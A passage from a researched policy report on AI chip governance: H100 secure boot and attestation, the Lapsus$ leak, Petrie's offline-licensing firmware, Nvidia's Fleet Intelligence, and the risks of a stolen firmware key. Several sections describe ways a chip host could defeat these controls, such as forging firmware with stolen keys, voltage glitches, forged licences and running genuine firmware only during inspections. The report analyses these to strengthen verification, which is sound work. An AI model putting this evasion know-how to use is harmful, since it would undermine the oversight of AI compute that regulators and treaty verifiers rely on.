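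4. The smaller piece checks and loads the larger one, the resource manager, which sets up the chip and controls its resources while it runs.

The server's owner controls the driver and can overwrite the board's memory, so they can offer the chip any firmware. But they can't produce a signature that passes without Nvidia's private key. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents anyone from changing it until the next reset, according to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

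The signature in step 3 uses RSA, like the toy example with 33 and 3, but the number in place of 33 has about 925 digits. The public key arrives in the same message as the firmware. If the FSP accepted any key it received, an attacker could generate a new pair of keys, sign malicious firmware and send the matching public key with it. The chip must therefore compare the received key with something fixed inside the chip.

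Chip makers often store a hash of the genuine public key for this purpose, either in read-only memory or in fuses, which are tiny links that can't be restored once burned. A 384-bit hash takes an eighth of the space of a 3,072-bit key. Nvidia probably does something similar, but its product briefs don't specify where the H100 keeps its reference copy.

Ampere, the generation before the H100's Hopper, needed more steps to reach the same result. A read-only program in one of the chip's security microcontrollers checked a highly privileged piece of firmware, which then checked the resource manager, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. The driver had to find the pieces and start them in the right order. Hopper replaced most of this with the single message to the FSP.

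Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, starts the same way. Gu and colleagues concluded from the driver's code that, from Blackwell onwards, another security processor on the chip can also start the resource manager, and they think Nvidia is gradually moving security functions to that processor. The other changes Nvidia describes for Blackwell mainly protect customers' data. For example, Blackwell can encrypt the traffic between chips in the same server, which Hopper leaves unencrypted.

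### The version counter and key revocation

The CEC on the H100 also provides rollback protection and key revocation, according to a later product brief from Nvidia (2024).

Rollback protection works only if someone raises the counter after an update. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) therefore recommended raising the counter along with the update and using attestation to confirm the increase. He wasn't sure that Nvidia's attestation reports include the counter's value, and suggested adding it if they don't.

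Nvidia does restrict some downgrades. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, going from version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for its Hopper server boards back to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported" for customers who use its confidential-computing features. The chip may block the older version, or Nvidia may just refuse to help anyone who installs it.

It is also unclear how much of the firmware the counter covers. Nvidia's brief describes rollback protection in connection with the firmware in the board's memory. The Linux kernel documentation doesn't mention a counter in the exchange that starts the firmware supplied with the driver. The documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* shows that on Ampere, at least one firmware image can carry several signatures and a list of their versions, probably so that the same image can run on chips whose counters have different values.

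A version counter offers little protection against a stolen key, because the thief can give the counterfeit firmware a higher version number. Revoking the key would make the chip reject everything signed with it, old or new. The chip would then need a second public key that it already trusts, or it would have no firmware left to run. Nvidia's brief doesn't explain how the CEC revokes a key or how many spare keys it has.

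Some of Nvidia's older cards can't revoke a key at all. According to Nvidia's (2023) product brief for the A16, an Ampere card, the main chip had secure boot and rollback protection, but only the CEC could revoke keys or attest to the firmware. Nvidia then ran short of CEC chips. In a notice to customers, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, it offered versions of six cards without the chip, including the 80-gigabyte A100, which is widely used for AI. Nvidia expected the remaining protection to be enough for most customers.

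As a result, if a firmware key were stolen, one A100 card might be able to stop trusting it while another in the same data centre would have no documented way to do so. Customers can tell the two versions of the A16 apart by part number or with a software command. H100s may also vary, since an Nvidia engineer quoted by Gu and colleagues listed the CEC as the first link in the chain only "if present".

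### How an H100 proves what it is running

Secure boot doesn't tell anyone outside the data centre which firmware a chip has loaded. Nvidia built attestation into the H100 for confidential computing, a set of features that lets customers process private data on a cloud company's servers without the company being able to read it. The customer is in much the same position as the verifier of an AI agreement, and the cloud company is in the position of the host. As Gu and colleagues reconstructed it, the process works like this:

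1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key into each chip and issues a certificate for it. This device identity key never changes.
2. When the chip starts, it combines a secret from its fuses with measurements of certain firmware to produce another pair of keys, which it uses only for attestation. The device identity key signs a certificate for this pair.
3. The customer's software collects a chain of five certificates, which leads from the attestation key through the individual chip and its model up to Nvidia. Two come from the chip and the other three from the driver. A hostile driver could supply a fake certificate for the top of the chain, so the software uses its own copy of that one. It also asks an Nvidia server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
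4. The chip sends a signed report with 64 records, each containing a hash of a piece of firmware or a setting.
5. The software downloads a list of the correct hashes, which Nvidia has signed, and compares them with the report. If any hash differs, the chip fails the check.

If a cloud company somehow got an H100 to run firmware with one altered instruction, the firmware's hash wouldn't match the one on Nvidia's list, and the customer could refuse to send data. This check could fail if the altered firmware is part of what measures the chip and signs the report, because it might then report the hash the customer expects.

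Customers can run the comparison themselves or send the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. Even if they run it themselves, they still depend on Nvidia. For example, Intel's service can check Nvidia chips with a local program, but that program gets the correct hashes and certificate status from Nvidia.

Nvidia can also use these servers to withdraw approval from old software. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells customers to change their driver or firmware if their version has been revoked. Revoking a version this way is separate from revoking a key inside the chip. The chip could presumably keep running the old version, and only people who request a report from it would find out that Nvidia no longer approves of it.

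Nvidia thus signs the firmware, certifies the chips, publishes the correct hashes and runs the main service that compares them. Attestation can show a customer that a chip is running Nvidia-approved firmware, but the customer has to trust Nvidia about what that firmware does. The white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that confidential computing is meant to withstand, which is consistent with CNAS's warning about attackers who have physical possession of the hardware.

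### Two separate signing systems

The Windows certificates and the firmware keys belong to separate systems, as this table shows:

| | Leaked Windows certificates | Firmware keys for H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| What the private key signs | Drivers and other Windows programs | Firmware that runs inside the chip |
| Who checks the signature | Windows, on each PC | The CEC if there is one, the FSP, and firmware that the FSP has already checked |
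| Where the check is stored | In Windows, which Microsoft can update | In read-only memory inside the chip, which nobody can update |
| Whether the key expires | Yes, but Windows made an exception for old driver certificates | The documented check doesn't include a date |
| How to revoke it | The certificate authority revokes the certificate, and Microsoft blocks it in an update | The CEC can revoke a key, but Nvidia doesn't publish the method, and some Ampere cards have no CEC |
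| What a forged signature gains | Malicious code in the core of Windows, where it can switch off security software | Control over what the chip does, and possibly over what it reports |

A thief with the leaked Windows keys therefore can't sign firmware for an H100. The thief could sign a malicious driver, install it on an old Windows server and use it to send the chip counterfeit firmware. But the chip would check the firmware's signature against Nvidia's firmware key, and the check would fail. The FSP doesn't use VeriSign or any other certificate authority.

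### What was in the leak

The first archive Lapsus$ published was 18.8 gigabytes and unpacked to more than 400,000 files, mostly source code, according to AleksandarK's report for the hardware site TechPowerUp, *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code*.

Within days, TechPowerUp's readers were discussing the archive, and some wanted the firmware keys. One, who hoped to help Linux users install modified firmware on their own cards, asked a poster who had been looking through the files whether the keys were there. The poster replied, "I doubt it's there, but I haven't looked too closely." The same poster had found Nvidia's program for signing files and hoped that Nvidia wasn't "just keeping the keys in the main repository". This is the most direct public evidence about whether the archive contained firmware keys, but it is weak because it comes from an anonymous commenter who had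 only looked quickly.

The signing application wouldn't let anyone forge a signature without the key, but its code might help an intruder understand how Nvidia's signing system works. The poster had already noticed that the program's encryption used a fixed starting value, a possible weakness because that value should normally change each time.

Lapsus$ claimed to have private tools and "everything about falcon", according to Digital Trends, and added, "we know what is valuable". Falcon is Nvidia's name for the family of microcontrollers that check signatures on Ampere and earlier chips. Documents about them could help someone look for a flaw in the check that would let unsigned firmware run without a key. However, the group didn't say it had the firmware keys, which would have been among the most valuable things it could steal from Nvidia.

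The group also told people to build their own way around Nvidia's mining limit. It said it wouldn't release a finished tool because the tool might permanently disable someone's card, but that "any developer with a good brain can compile what we gave you", according to ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. If the workaround required changes to signed firmware, a developer would also have needed the signing key.

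The public record shows only that Windows certificates leaked. No one has reported finding firmware keys in the files that Lapsus$ published, which is modest evidence that they weren't there. Thousands of people could download the archive, and many miners and hobbyists had a reason to search it. Anyone who used the keys to remove the mining limit would probably have attracted attention.

The silence is much weaker evidence about the unpublished files. Lapsus$ said it had spent a week with administrator access to Nvidia's systems, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets*. A government that bought or stole a firmware key from the group would keep quiet, since Nvidia could try to revoke the key once it knew. Nvidia's own silence doesn't reveal much either, because its public statement on 1 March didn't mention the Windows certificates, which had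 leaked.

### How well does Nvidia guard its keys?

The theft shows that Nvidia still had two private keys within hackers' reach years after their certificates had expired. Nvidia could have destroyed both keys without affecting any driver it had already signed, because a computer needs only the public key to check a signature. Nvidia may well forget about old keys in other departments too.

But Nvidia had good reasons to protect the firmware keys better than its Windows keys. An expired certificate looks worthless to anyone who doesn't know about the exception in Windows, so an employee might have left its key on a server. A lost firmware key is also harder to replace. A publisher that loses a Windows key can sign its next driver with a new certificate, but a firmware key has to match something fixed inside chips that Nvidia has already sold, and replacing it may be impossible on cards without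 a CEC.

Some evidence suggests that Nvidia protects its other hardware keys carefully. Documentation for its network switches describes several levels of identity keys. A central internal service stores the top key, headquarters holds another below it, and each factory has its own for certifying devices. If someone broke into a factory, Nvidia could revoke that factory's key and keep the rest. But these keys identify devices and don't sign firmware. The documentation also dates from years after the theft, and Nvidia may have tightened its security in between because of Lapsus$.

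Firmware keys are also at a disadvantage compared with forgotten certificates because Nvidia has to keep using them. The resource manager usually comes with the driver, so Nvidia needs to sign new firmware regularly, and its engineers need some way to request signatures. Even if the key is in a hardware security module, an intruder with administrator access, which Lapsus$ claimed to have had for a week, might add a file to the signing queue. The intruder would then have validly signed malicious firmware, and there would be no key theft to report. Only Nvidia could rule this out, by comparing its signing records with the firmware it meant to release.

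## How could governance firmware be added to chips already sold?

A vendor could write governance firmware, sign it and release it as an ordinary update. Owners would have to install it and give up the option to return to the old version. The most detailed public plan of this kind is James Petrie's 2024 design for offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops computing unless its owner keeps supplying licences from a regulator. Petrie thought the firmware could reach new and existing chips within 12 months in the best case.

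Nobody seems to have built governance firmware that can be added to chips already sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) classifies hardware-enforced licensing as plausible but lacking a working prototype. Nvidia monitors more than 100,000 chips through a service called Fleet Intelligence, but this is an ordinary program that runs on the server and doesn't change the chips' firmware.

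### What a licence contains

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) and a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had both outlined offline licensing in January 2024. Petrie set out to design the simplest version that might work on chips people already owned. Each licence is a small file with three numbers in it:

- the device number of the one chip it is for
- the licence's own number, which is higher for each new licence
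- the number of clock cycles that the chip may run

The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie chose to meter clock cycles, the ticks of the electronic pulse that paces a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to the time a chip spends in use, which keeps the rules simple. AI chips probably also have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them for signs of tampering.

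But a cycle count doesn't show what the chip is computing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other things a chip could meter, such as energy, arithmetic operations or traffic between chips, some of which are better clues to AI training.

With the new firmware installed, a chip would go through these steps each time it starts:

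1. After secure boot, it looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the device number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance makes sense (a negative number wouldn't). It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key.
3. If it has no licence that passes, it displays an error message and refuses to compute.
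4. If a licence passes, the chip records the licence number as used, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

Suppose a chip has used licences up to number 52, and its owner now loads number 53. If the owner copies the file to a second chip, the device number won't match. If the owner loads it again on the same chip next week, the licence number will no longer be higher than the last one used. If the owner edits the file to allow more cycles, the regulator's signature won't match.

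"Offline" means the chip itself never has to contact the regulator. The owner of a data centre with no internet connection could collect the device numbers, email them to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

### How long a licence lasts

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. He doesn't give a clock speed, but at 1.755 gigahertz (1.755 billion cycles a second), the licence would last 10^15 ÷ (1.755 × 10^9) ≈ 570,000 seconds, or about 6.6 days.

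A chip that ran all year would need about 55 such licences, and a data centre with 10,000 chips would need about 1,500 a day. A computer can easily sign that many files, and Petrie expects owners and regulators to automate most of the work. O'Gara and colleagues still list running such a scheme across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open problem. The regulator also has to decide who should get a licence, which a signing program can't do.

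Turning the chip off wastes whatever is left of the licence. Petrie accepts this because saving the remaining balance safely is hard. If the chip kept the balance in ordinary memory, the owner could copy that memory while the balance was full, run the chip until the balance was nearly used up and then write the old copy back. Signing the saved balance wouldn't help, because the old copy would have a valid signature too.

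The list of used licences has the same weakness, so Petrie would keep it in the chip's fuses, which the owner can't reset. But an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last 660 days of continuous running, and every restart would shorten that. Petrie's solution is to make the licences larger. A licence for 10^16 cycles would last 66 days, so 100 bits would cover 18 years, but a thief could also keep using a stolen chip for up to 66 days.

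If a chip has no suitable memory, Petrie suggests that it produce a request containing a random number each time it starts. The regulator signs the request, and the owner can't reuse the reply because the next request will contain a different number. This is simpler to secure but much less "offline", since the owner can't restart the chip without a reply from the regulator.

### The regulator depends on the vendor

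To check a licence, the chip needs a trustworthy copy of the regulator's public key. Petrie puts this key inside the firmware file, which creates a chain with the vendor near the top:

1. The root of trust in the hardware establishes which firmware signatures the chip accepts, namely the vendor's.
2. The vendor's signature covers the whole firmware file, including the licence check and the regulator's public key.
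3. The regulator's signature covers each licence.

An owner can't replace the regulator's key, because any change to the file would break the vendor's signature. But the vendor could sign a new version with a different key, or with no licence check at all, and the chip would accept it as a normal update. The regulator's power to switch off chips therefore lasts only as long as the vendor keeps signing firmware that contains the regulator's key and the licence check.

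Petrie thinks the chip maker probably shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because it has commercial interests and might not want the bad publicity of refusing a customer. He would let it distribute the licences from its existing servers after the regulator had signed them. The chip maker then wouldn't make the everyday decisions, but it could still overrule all of them with one firmware update.

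He also suggests that several regulators could sign each licence, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that a thief with one regulator's key couldn't forge licences. This is a good precaution, but the rule about how many signatures a licence needs would also be in the firmware, so the vendor could remove it without asking the regulators.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a variant in which the chip stores the regulator's public key in memory that nobody can modify. A designer could include this in a new chip, but on an existing one, a 256-bit hash of the key might fill all the spare fuse space that Petrie hopes to use for licence numbers. And if firmware still performed the check, the vendor could sign a version that ignored the stored key. To make the regulator independent of the vendor, the check would have to be in hardware that the vendor can't update.

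Petrie warns that someone who stole the vendor's private key, or persuaded an employee to add a back door, could make modified firmware look legitimate.

### Getting owners to install it

For new chips, the factory could load the licensing firmware and raise the version counter before they went on sale. Adding the firmware to chips already in data centres is harder, because their owners would be installing something that only restricts what they can do with the chips.

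Petrie's first choice is a law that compels owners to update. Where that isn't possible, he would use export rules. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, gives some buyers a "presumption of approval", meaning that it expects to grant their applications. It could withdraw this status from buyers who didn't update their existing chips. The vendor could also make the update a condition of the warranty.

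These measures should work well on a large cloud company that wants to buy next year's chips, but they would have little effect on a smuggler, who has no export status or warranty to lose. Petrie argues that licensing would make smuggled chips useless, which is plausible for a chip that left the factory with the new firmware and a raised counter. The argument doesn't apply to the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers may already have brought into China. Some of their owners might get the licensing firmware by installing a newer driver, since Nvidia supplies part of its firmware with its drivers, but they could keep the old driver instead.

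Vendors would also need a reason to cooperate, because some of their customers would strongly object. Petrie suggests that the US government could let them sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. CNAS similarly proposed that the Commerce Department promise firms future access to export markets if they built in a specified set of security features. One of its examples was easing the rules for lower-risk customers in China.

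### Proving that the old version is gone

A regulator can't rely only on attestation of the current firmware. Suppose licensing begins with version 8. The owner could install it and obtain a genuine attestation report showing version 8. If the chip's version counter is still at 7, the owner could then reinstall version 7 and compute without a licence. Petrie therefore also wants evidence that the counter has reached 8.

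Later mistakes by the vendor are harder to deal with. Suppose version 9 has a flaw that lets owners skip the licence check, and version 10 fixes it. An owner who stayed on version 8 can still install version 9, since it has a valid signature and is newer than the counter requires. The regulator could refuse further licences until the owner moved to version 10, but a chip running version 9 could work without them.

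Petrie points out that one faulty release could therefore remain exploitable indefinitely on any chip whose owner hadn't already installed a later version. He wants the vendor to test every version thoroughly before release. He also suggests that outside researchers try to break the design and that chip makers pay rewards to people who report flaws privately.

Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. If the regulator sent ten of Petrie's sample licences at once, a chip could run for 66 days after the regulator decided to stop it. Sending fewer at a time would shorten this period but create more work. Petrie suggests that, before issuing new licences, the regulator could ask for an attestation report showing that a chip had used its old ones.

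### How soon, and how secure?

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take roughly three months and a more robust version six. He thought licensing firmware would probably be simpler to build than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, which Lapsus$ wanted removed, because it doesn't have to identify what kind of job a chip is running. The comparison isn't entirely encouraging, because Lapsus$ was offering to sell a way around the mining limit within about a year.

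He described his design as a best guess because chip makers publish few details about their security features. Nvidia's product brief implies that the H100 has the features he considers essential, but it doesn't specify how much secure memory is free for recording licences.

The main weakness is that the owner has physical access to the chip, and might interfere with the wires that carry the meter's signals or disable the circuit that halts the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes another well-known attack, the voltage glitch. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's power supply just as the chip checks the signature. A chip with no protection against this may accept the false firmware. Designers can make the attack harder by having the chip repeat important checks and compare the results.

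Petrie defends his design by arguing that such physical attacks may need expensive equipment and would be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so an attacker would gain little by unlocking five. He also proposes that inspectors visit data centres unannounced to count the chips and look for signs of tampering. A flaw in the firmware would be much worse than a physical attack, because an owner could exploit it on every chip at almost no extra cost.

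### Firmware now or hardware later

CNAS saw firmware as the first stage of a longer programme. It suggested that in the short term, exporters could use a firmware update to put an early operating licence on chips and link it to the terms of the export licence. It recommended this as an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of smuggling. The next stage would be hardware that visibly shows tampering, which might be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later chips would resist tampering well enough to need fewer inspections. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

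*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also gives firmware a limited role. It proposes that chips report their location and need periodic authorisation, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. It doesn't present firmware as a replacement for export controls.

The case for using firmware anyway is mostly about time, since vendors keep producing chips without any governance features. O'Gara and colleagues call approaches that people can add to existing chips "especially valuable" for this reason. The published estimates look like this:

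| Approach | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing firmware for new and existing chips | Up to 12 months, in the best case | Petrie |
| A secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure added to existing chips or servers | 1 to 3 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) |
| New chips with stronger security, including the time until they make up most of the stock | 2 to 5 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
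| New chips with built-in governance hardware, until older chips are no longer useful for frontier AI | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

Petrie and Aarne reached the last figure by adding two periods: one to four years to change the leading chip designs, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to displace the old. They had to guess at the first because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules. All of these estimates come from a fairly small circle of researchers outside the chip companies. Petrie also co-wrote the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, and Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report.

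According to Petrie and Aarne, firmware has one security advantage over an added device because it can run on the AI chip itself, where signals are harder to intercept. But outsiders would struggle to verify what firmware on a proprietary chip does. A small separate processor would be easier to verify, because its designers could publish its whole design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Firmware also requires substantial help from the company that signs it. For some parts of a server, such as the network card, that company doesn't have to be the AI chip's designer.

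They also suggest that the regulator could renew a simple licence only after auditors had received evidence about what the owner had been computing. Separate software would produce this evidence, and the owner would have a reason to supply it, because the chips would otherwise stop working. Under an AI agreement, a host that refused to account for a large training run would lose the use of its chips within days or weeks, depending on the size of the licences.

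Ansari is more sceptical. He considers reusing a chip's existing performance counters the cheapest way to meter computing but the weakest against a determined opponent, because the counters were designed for finding faults and can be reached through firmware interfaces. How much this weakness matters depends on who is trying to cheat. Ansari thinks signed firmware and secure boot can, in principle, stop companies from avoiding a fee or a reporting rule, since such companies would mostly attack the software. A well-funded group could attempt voltage glitches. A state with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and edit its circuits, though doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. He is more worried that a state might insert a back door during design or manufacture.

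Firmware therefore looks better suited to export controls or domestic regulation than to a treaty between rivals. A cloud company could lose its business if an inspector found altered chips. A state that had decided to cheat on a treaty could assign its best engineers to defeating the firmware and keep inspectors out. Firmware might still be useful until better hardware arrives, particularly if the treaty also allows inspections, but the verifier would be unwise to rely on it alone.

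### What Nvidia has deployed

Fleet Intelligence shows how much a vendor can do without changing the firmware. Nvidia first announced the service in 2025 as an optional install that would help customers track their chips' power use, temperature and faults. The developer post introducing the finished product was published in May 2026, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Dylan Martin, 2026).

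In that post, Nvidia describes an "agent", a small program that the customer installs on each server. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, installation takes a few Linux commands, and the customer enrols the agent with a token, a kind of password that expires after a period the customer chooses. The agent collects data about the server and its chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can see it on a dashboard. The agent is read-only, so it can't change settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

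The agent also uses the attestation features Nvidia developed for confidential computing. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, it obtains signed measurements from each chip and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service for checking. The service supports Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but provides attestation only for the last two. It therefore can't confirm the firmware of a Hopper chip such as the H100 this way, even though the H100 can produce attestation reports. In December 2025, most of the largest publicly documented clusters still ran on Hopper chips.

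None of this is governance firmware, because the chip's firmware is unchanged and the agent that measures and reports runs on a server the owner controls. The owner could switch the agent off or leave some servers out when enrolling. Since the source code is public, they could probably also run an altered agent that reported false power or usage figures. Faking the attestation results would be much harder, because the chip signs those itself.

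According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, the service can't switch off a chip either, though if Nvidia used it to find smuggled chips in China, the data might help the company work out how they got there.

Nvidia has nonetheless begun to require the tool from some customers. In early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited Bloomberg. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that all "neocloud" providers outside the US, companies that mostly rent out AI chips to developers, would have to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. Until then the service had been largely voluntary, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes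 GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

According to the announcement, the tool covers over 100,000 data-centre chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped roughly 10 million AI chips by the end of 2025, so the tool covers about 1% of them. The new requirement should raise that share, but it doesn't apply to American cloud companies, and smugglers are unlikely to enrol.

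The episode is still useful evidence about how to get owners to install something. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin he worried that the new export rules would slow business with honest customers. But if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get approval for chips, he said, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". Petrie had expected export approval to have roughly this effect.

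Nvidia could presumably use the same pressure to get a firmware update installed, but it would be a much bigger request. A customer can delete the agent in a minute, whereas licensing firmware with a raised version counter would be practically impossible to remove, and a mistake in it could halt thousands of chips mid-job. Nvidia also assured customers when it first announced the service that its chips have no kill switches, and it would have trouble saying the same of a chip that stops when its licence runs out.

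## What would a stolen firmware key allow, and could it be revoked?

A host with a stolen firmware key could replace the governance firmware on every chip that accepts the key. The chips would then compute without a licence, and the vendor couldn't restore the licence check unless the host allowed it. The verifier might still detect the forged firmware through attestation, because its hash differs from that of the genuine version.

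Chip makers have mostly designed their security features to protect users from outsiders. When those features are used for governance, O'Gara and colleagues point out, the users themselves could be the attackers. The main worry is therefore that the chips' host will steal the key or buy it from someone who has.

### Four keys worth stealing

Suppose a host has 100,000 licensed chips and wants to train a model that an agreement forbids. Four kinds of private key could help it.

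The vendor's firmware key would be the most useful to a host, which could sign a version with no licence check, or with a meter that always shows a low figure. The chips would load it like any other update. The verifier would lose control of the chips, and a successful start-up would no longer be evidence that they were running the agreed firmware. The theft could also harm an honest host, because a rival with the key could sign firmware that corrupts the host's calculations, though the rival would still need a way into the data centre to install it.

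A host with the regulator's licence key could issue itself unlimited valid licences, as Petrie (2025) warns in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The chips would still be running genuine firmware, so checking it would reveal nothing wrong. The regulator might still notice from the licence-use reports that Petrie proposed as a defence against stockpiling. If it has issued a chip's licences up to number 53 and the report shows that the chip has used number 61, someone else is issuing licences. The report would also need to include each licence's allowance, since a single forged licence could grant a very large one.

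If an attacker destroyed every copy of the licence key, the chips would stop working permanently once their licences ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy to guard.

Each chip also has its own device key, which it uses to sign its reports. If the host copied this key out of a chip, another device could sign reports as that chip, and the verifier would have no reliable evidence of what the original chip was doing. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a location check, in which a second chip with the copied key could respond from an approved country while the original was somewhere else. Gu and colleagues report that only one security processor on Nvidia's chips can read the device identity key. A host would therefore probably have to break into its chips one at a time.

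Losing the key that Nvidia uses to certify device keys would be much more dangerous, because a thief could create credentials for chips that don't exist. A manufacturer could also do this itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, warns that nothing in the design of remote attestation prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid reports for a fake device.

The fourth key signs the reference list, the vendor's list of correct firmware hashes. With this key alone, the host could add the hash of its forged firmware to the list, but its chips would refuse to run that firmware without a valid firmware signature. If the host also had the firmware-signing key, it could run the forged firmware and pass attestation. Someone could also frame an honest host by removing a genuine hash from the list, so that compliant chips failed the check.

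### Tampering with chips or stealing one key

A host without any of these keys could still tamper with its chips physically. The figures in this table are invented to show how the costs compare. They assume tampering costs $2,000 a chip and stealing the firmware key costs $20 million in total.

| Chips unlocked | Cost of tampering | Cost of stealing the key |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,000 | $20 million |
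| 10,000 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 100,000 | $200 million | $20 million |
| 1,000,000 | $2 billion | $20 million |

Obtaining the key is cheaper than tampering with the chips when more than 10,000 chips are involved. Frontier developers may use more than 100,000 H100s to train a model, according to O'Gara and colleagues, and at 100,000 chips the key costs a tenth as much as tampering.

However, a state might be willing to pay $200 million. At Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 per H100, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, so tampering with them would add less than 7% to the cost. Even the non-state attacker Petrie considers, a secret project with a $1 billion budget, could afford it.

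The labour may be a bigger obstacle than the money. If tampering took two hours of skilled work per chip (another invented figure), 100,000 chips would take 200,000 hours, or 100 technicians working for a year. Any of them might talk to a journalist or a foreign intelligence service. Tampering would also leave physical traces. If the host altered only 1% of its chips and inspectors examined 300 at random, the chance of missing every altered chip would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, assuming the inspectors could recognise the damage. Firmware signed with a stolen key needs only a few people and leaves no physical marks on the chip.

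Petrie suggests using separate licence keys for different batches of chips, so that a single theft unlocks only one batch. A vendor could do the same with firmware keys. If it divided 100,000 chips equally among ten keys, one stolen key would work on 10,000 of them. But the vendor would have to decide to do this before making the chips, and it would achieve little if all ten keys were kept in the same system.

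### Could attestation expose forged firmware?

A stolen firmware key defeats secure boot, because the chip checks only whether the signature is valid. Attestation instead compares the firmware's hash with a verifier's list of approved hashes. Suppose the hash of the genuine version 8 begins with 4f2a. The host removes the licence check, signs the altered file with the stolen key and labels it version 8 too, but its hash now begins with, say, 91c7. If the chip reports 91c7 and the list contains only 4f2a, the verifier detects the change despite the valid signature.

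This works only if code that the thief can't replace calculates the hash. Baker and colleagues warn that firmware normally attests to itself, so malicious firmware might hide its changes. They suggest that inspectors may need to take some chips apart and scan the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part that runs first.

Nvidia's design offers some protection against this, because the chip's attestation key depends partly on the hashes of certain firmware. If that firmware changes, so does the key, which then needs a new certificate signed with the device identity key. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a guide to its attestation results, lists a check that the firmware identifier in this certificate matches the chip's report. If fixed code computed the identifier before the forged firmware started, a report with the true hash would fail the comparison with the reference list, and a report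 with the expected hash wouldn't match the certificate.

It isn't clear whether fixed code does this on an H100. Gu and colleagues found that a 2023 conference talk attributed attestation to one security processor, while Nvidia's patents attributed it to another. They thought the difference was unimportant because both processors are inside the protected part of the chip. That is reasonable for a cloud customer who assumes Nvidia's firmware is genuine. After a key theft, though, it matters which steps run from read-only memory and which run from firmware that a thief could replace. If forged firmware could use the device identity key, it might be able to certify any hash the host's operator wanted.

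The verifier also needs a reference list that the thief can't change. Nvidia generates these lists when it builds the firmware and driver. Each list has its own signature, and according to Gu and colleagues, its certificates are separate from those of the chips. A thief who copied only the firmware key therefore couldn't add a hash to the list. An intruder who controlled Nvidia's build system might not need to steal any key, because the system could produce both the malicious firmware and a matching list entry.

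A verifier could reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of the list. Anyone can query Nvidia's service, according to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body. If the verifier downloaded the list weekly, it could question any entry that appeared without a public release. This would help against a later theft, but the original entries would still come from Nvidia. For agreements in which the verifier doesn't trust the chip's designer, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier and host work out the correct hashes together by simulating the start-up of a compliant chip.

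Attestation also can't detect changes to anything its report doesn't cover. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer asked on Nvidia's forum why the check still passed after he loaded a modified driver. According to the reply, the chip's signed measurements cover its fuses and firmware, including firmware that the driver supplies, but not the driver itself. If part of a usage meter were in the driver, a host could change that part without a stolen key.

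A report describes the chip only at the moment when the report is made, so a host could run genuine firmware during an inspection and restart the chips with a forged version afterwards. Baker and colleagues propose several ways to detect this, including checks at random times and a hardware counter that records how long a chip has run without properly signed firmware. The counter would not record time spent running forged firmware signed with a stolen key, because the signature would be valid. Random checks could still work, but they would be difficult in a data centre with no outside connection.

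Even if attestation exposes the forged firmware, it doesn't stop the chips from running. An offline licence is meant to halt a chip without anyone visiting the data centre, and the stolen key removes that ability immediately. The verifier may still detect the cheating, but would have to respond by other means, such as sanctions or a halt to chip sales.

### Who has to stop accepting the key?

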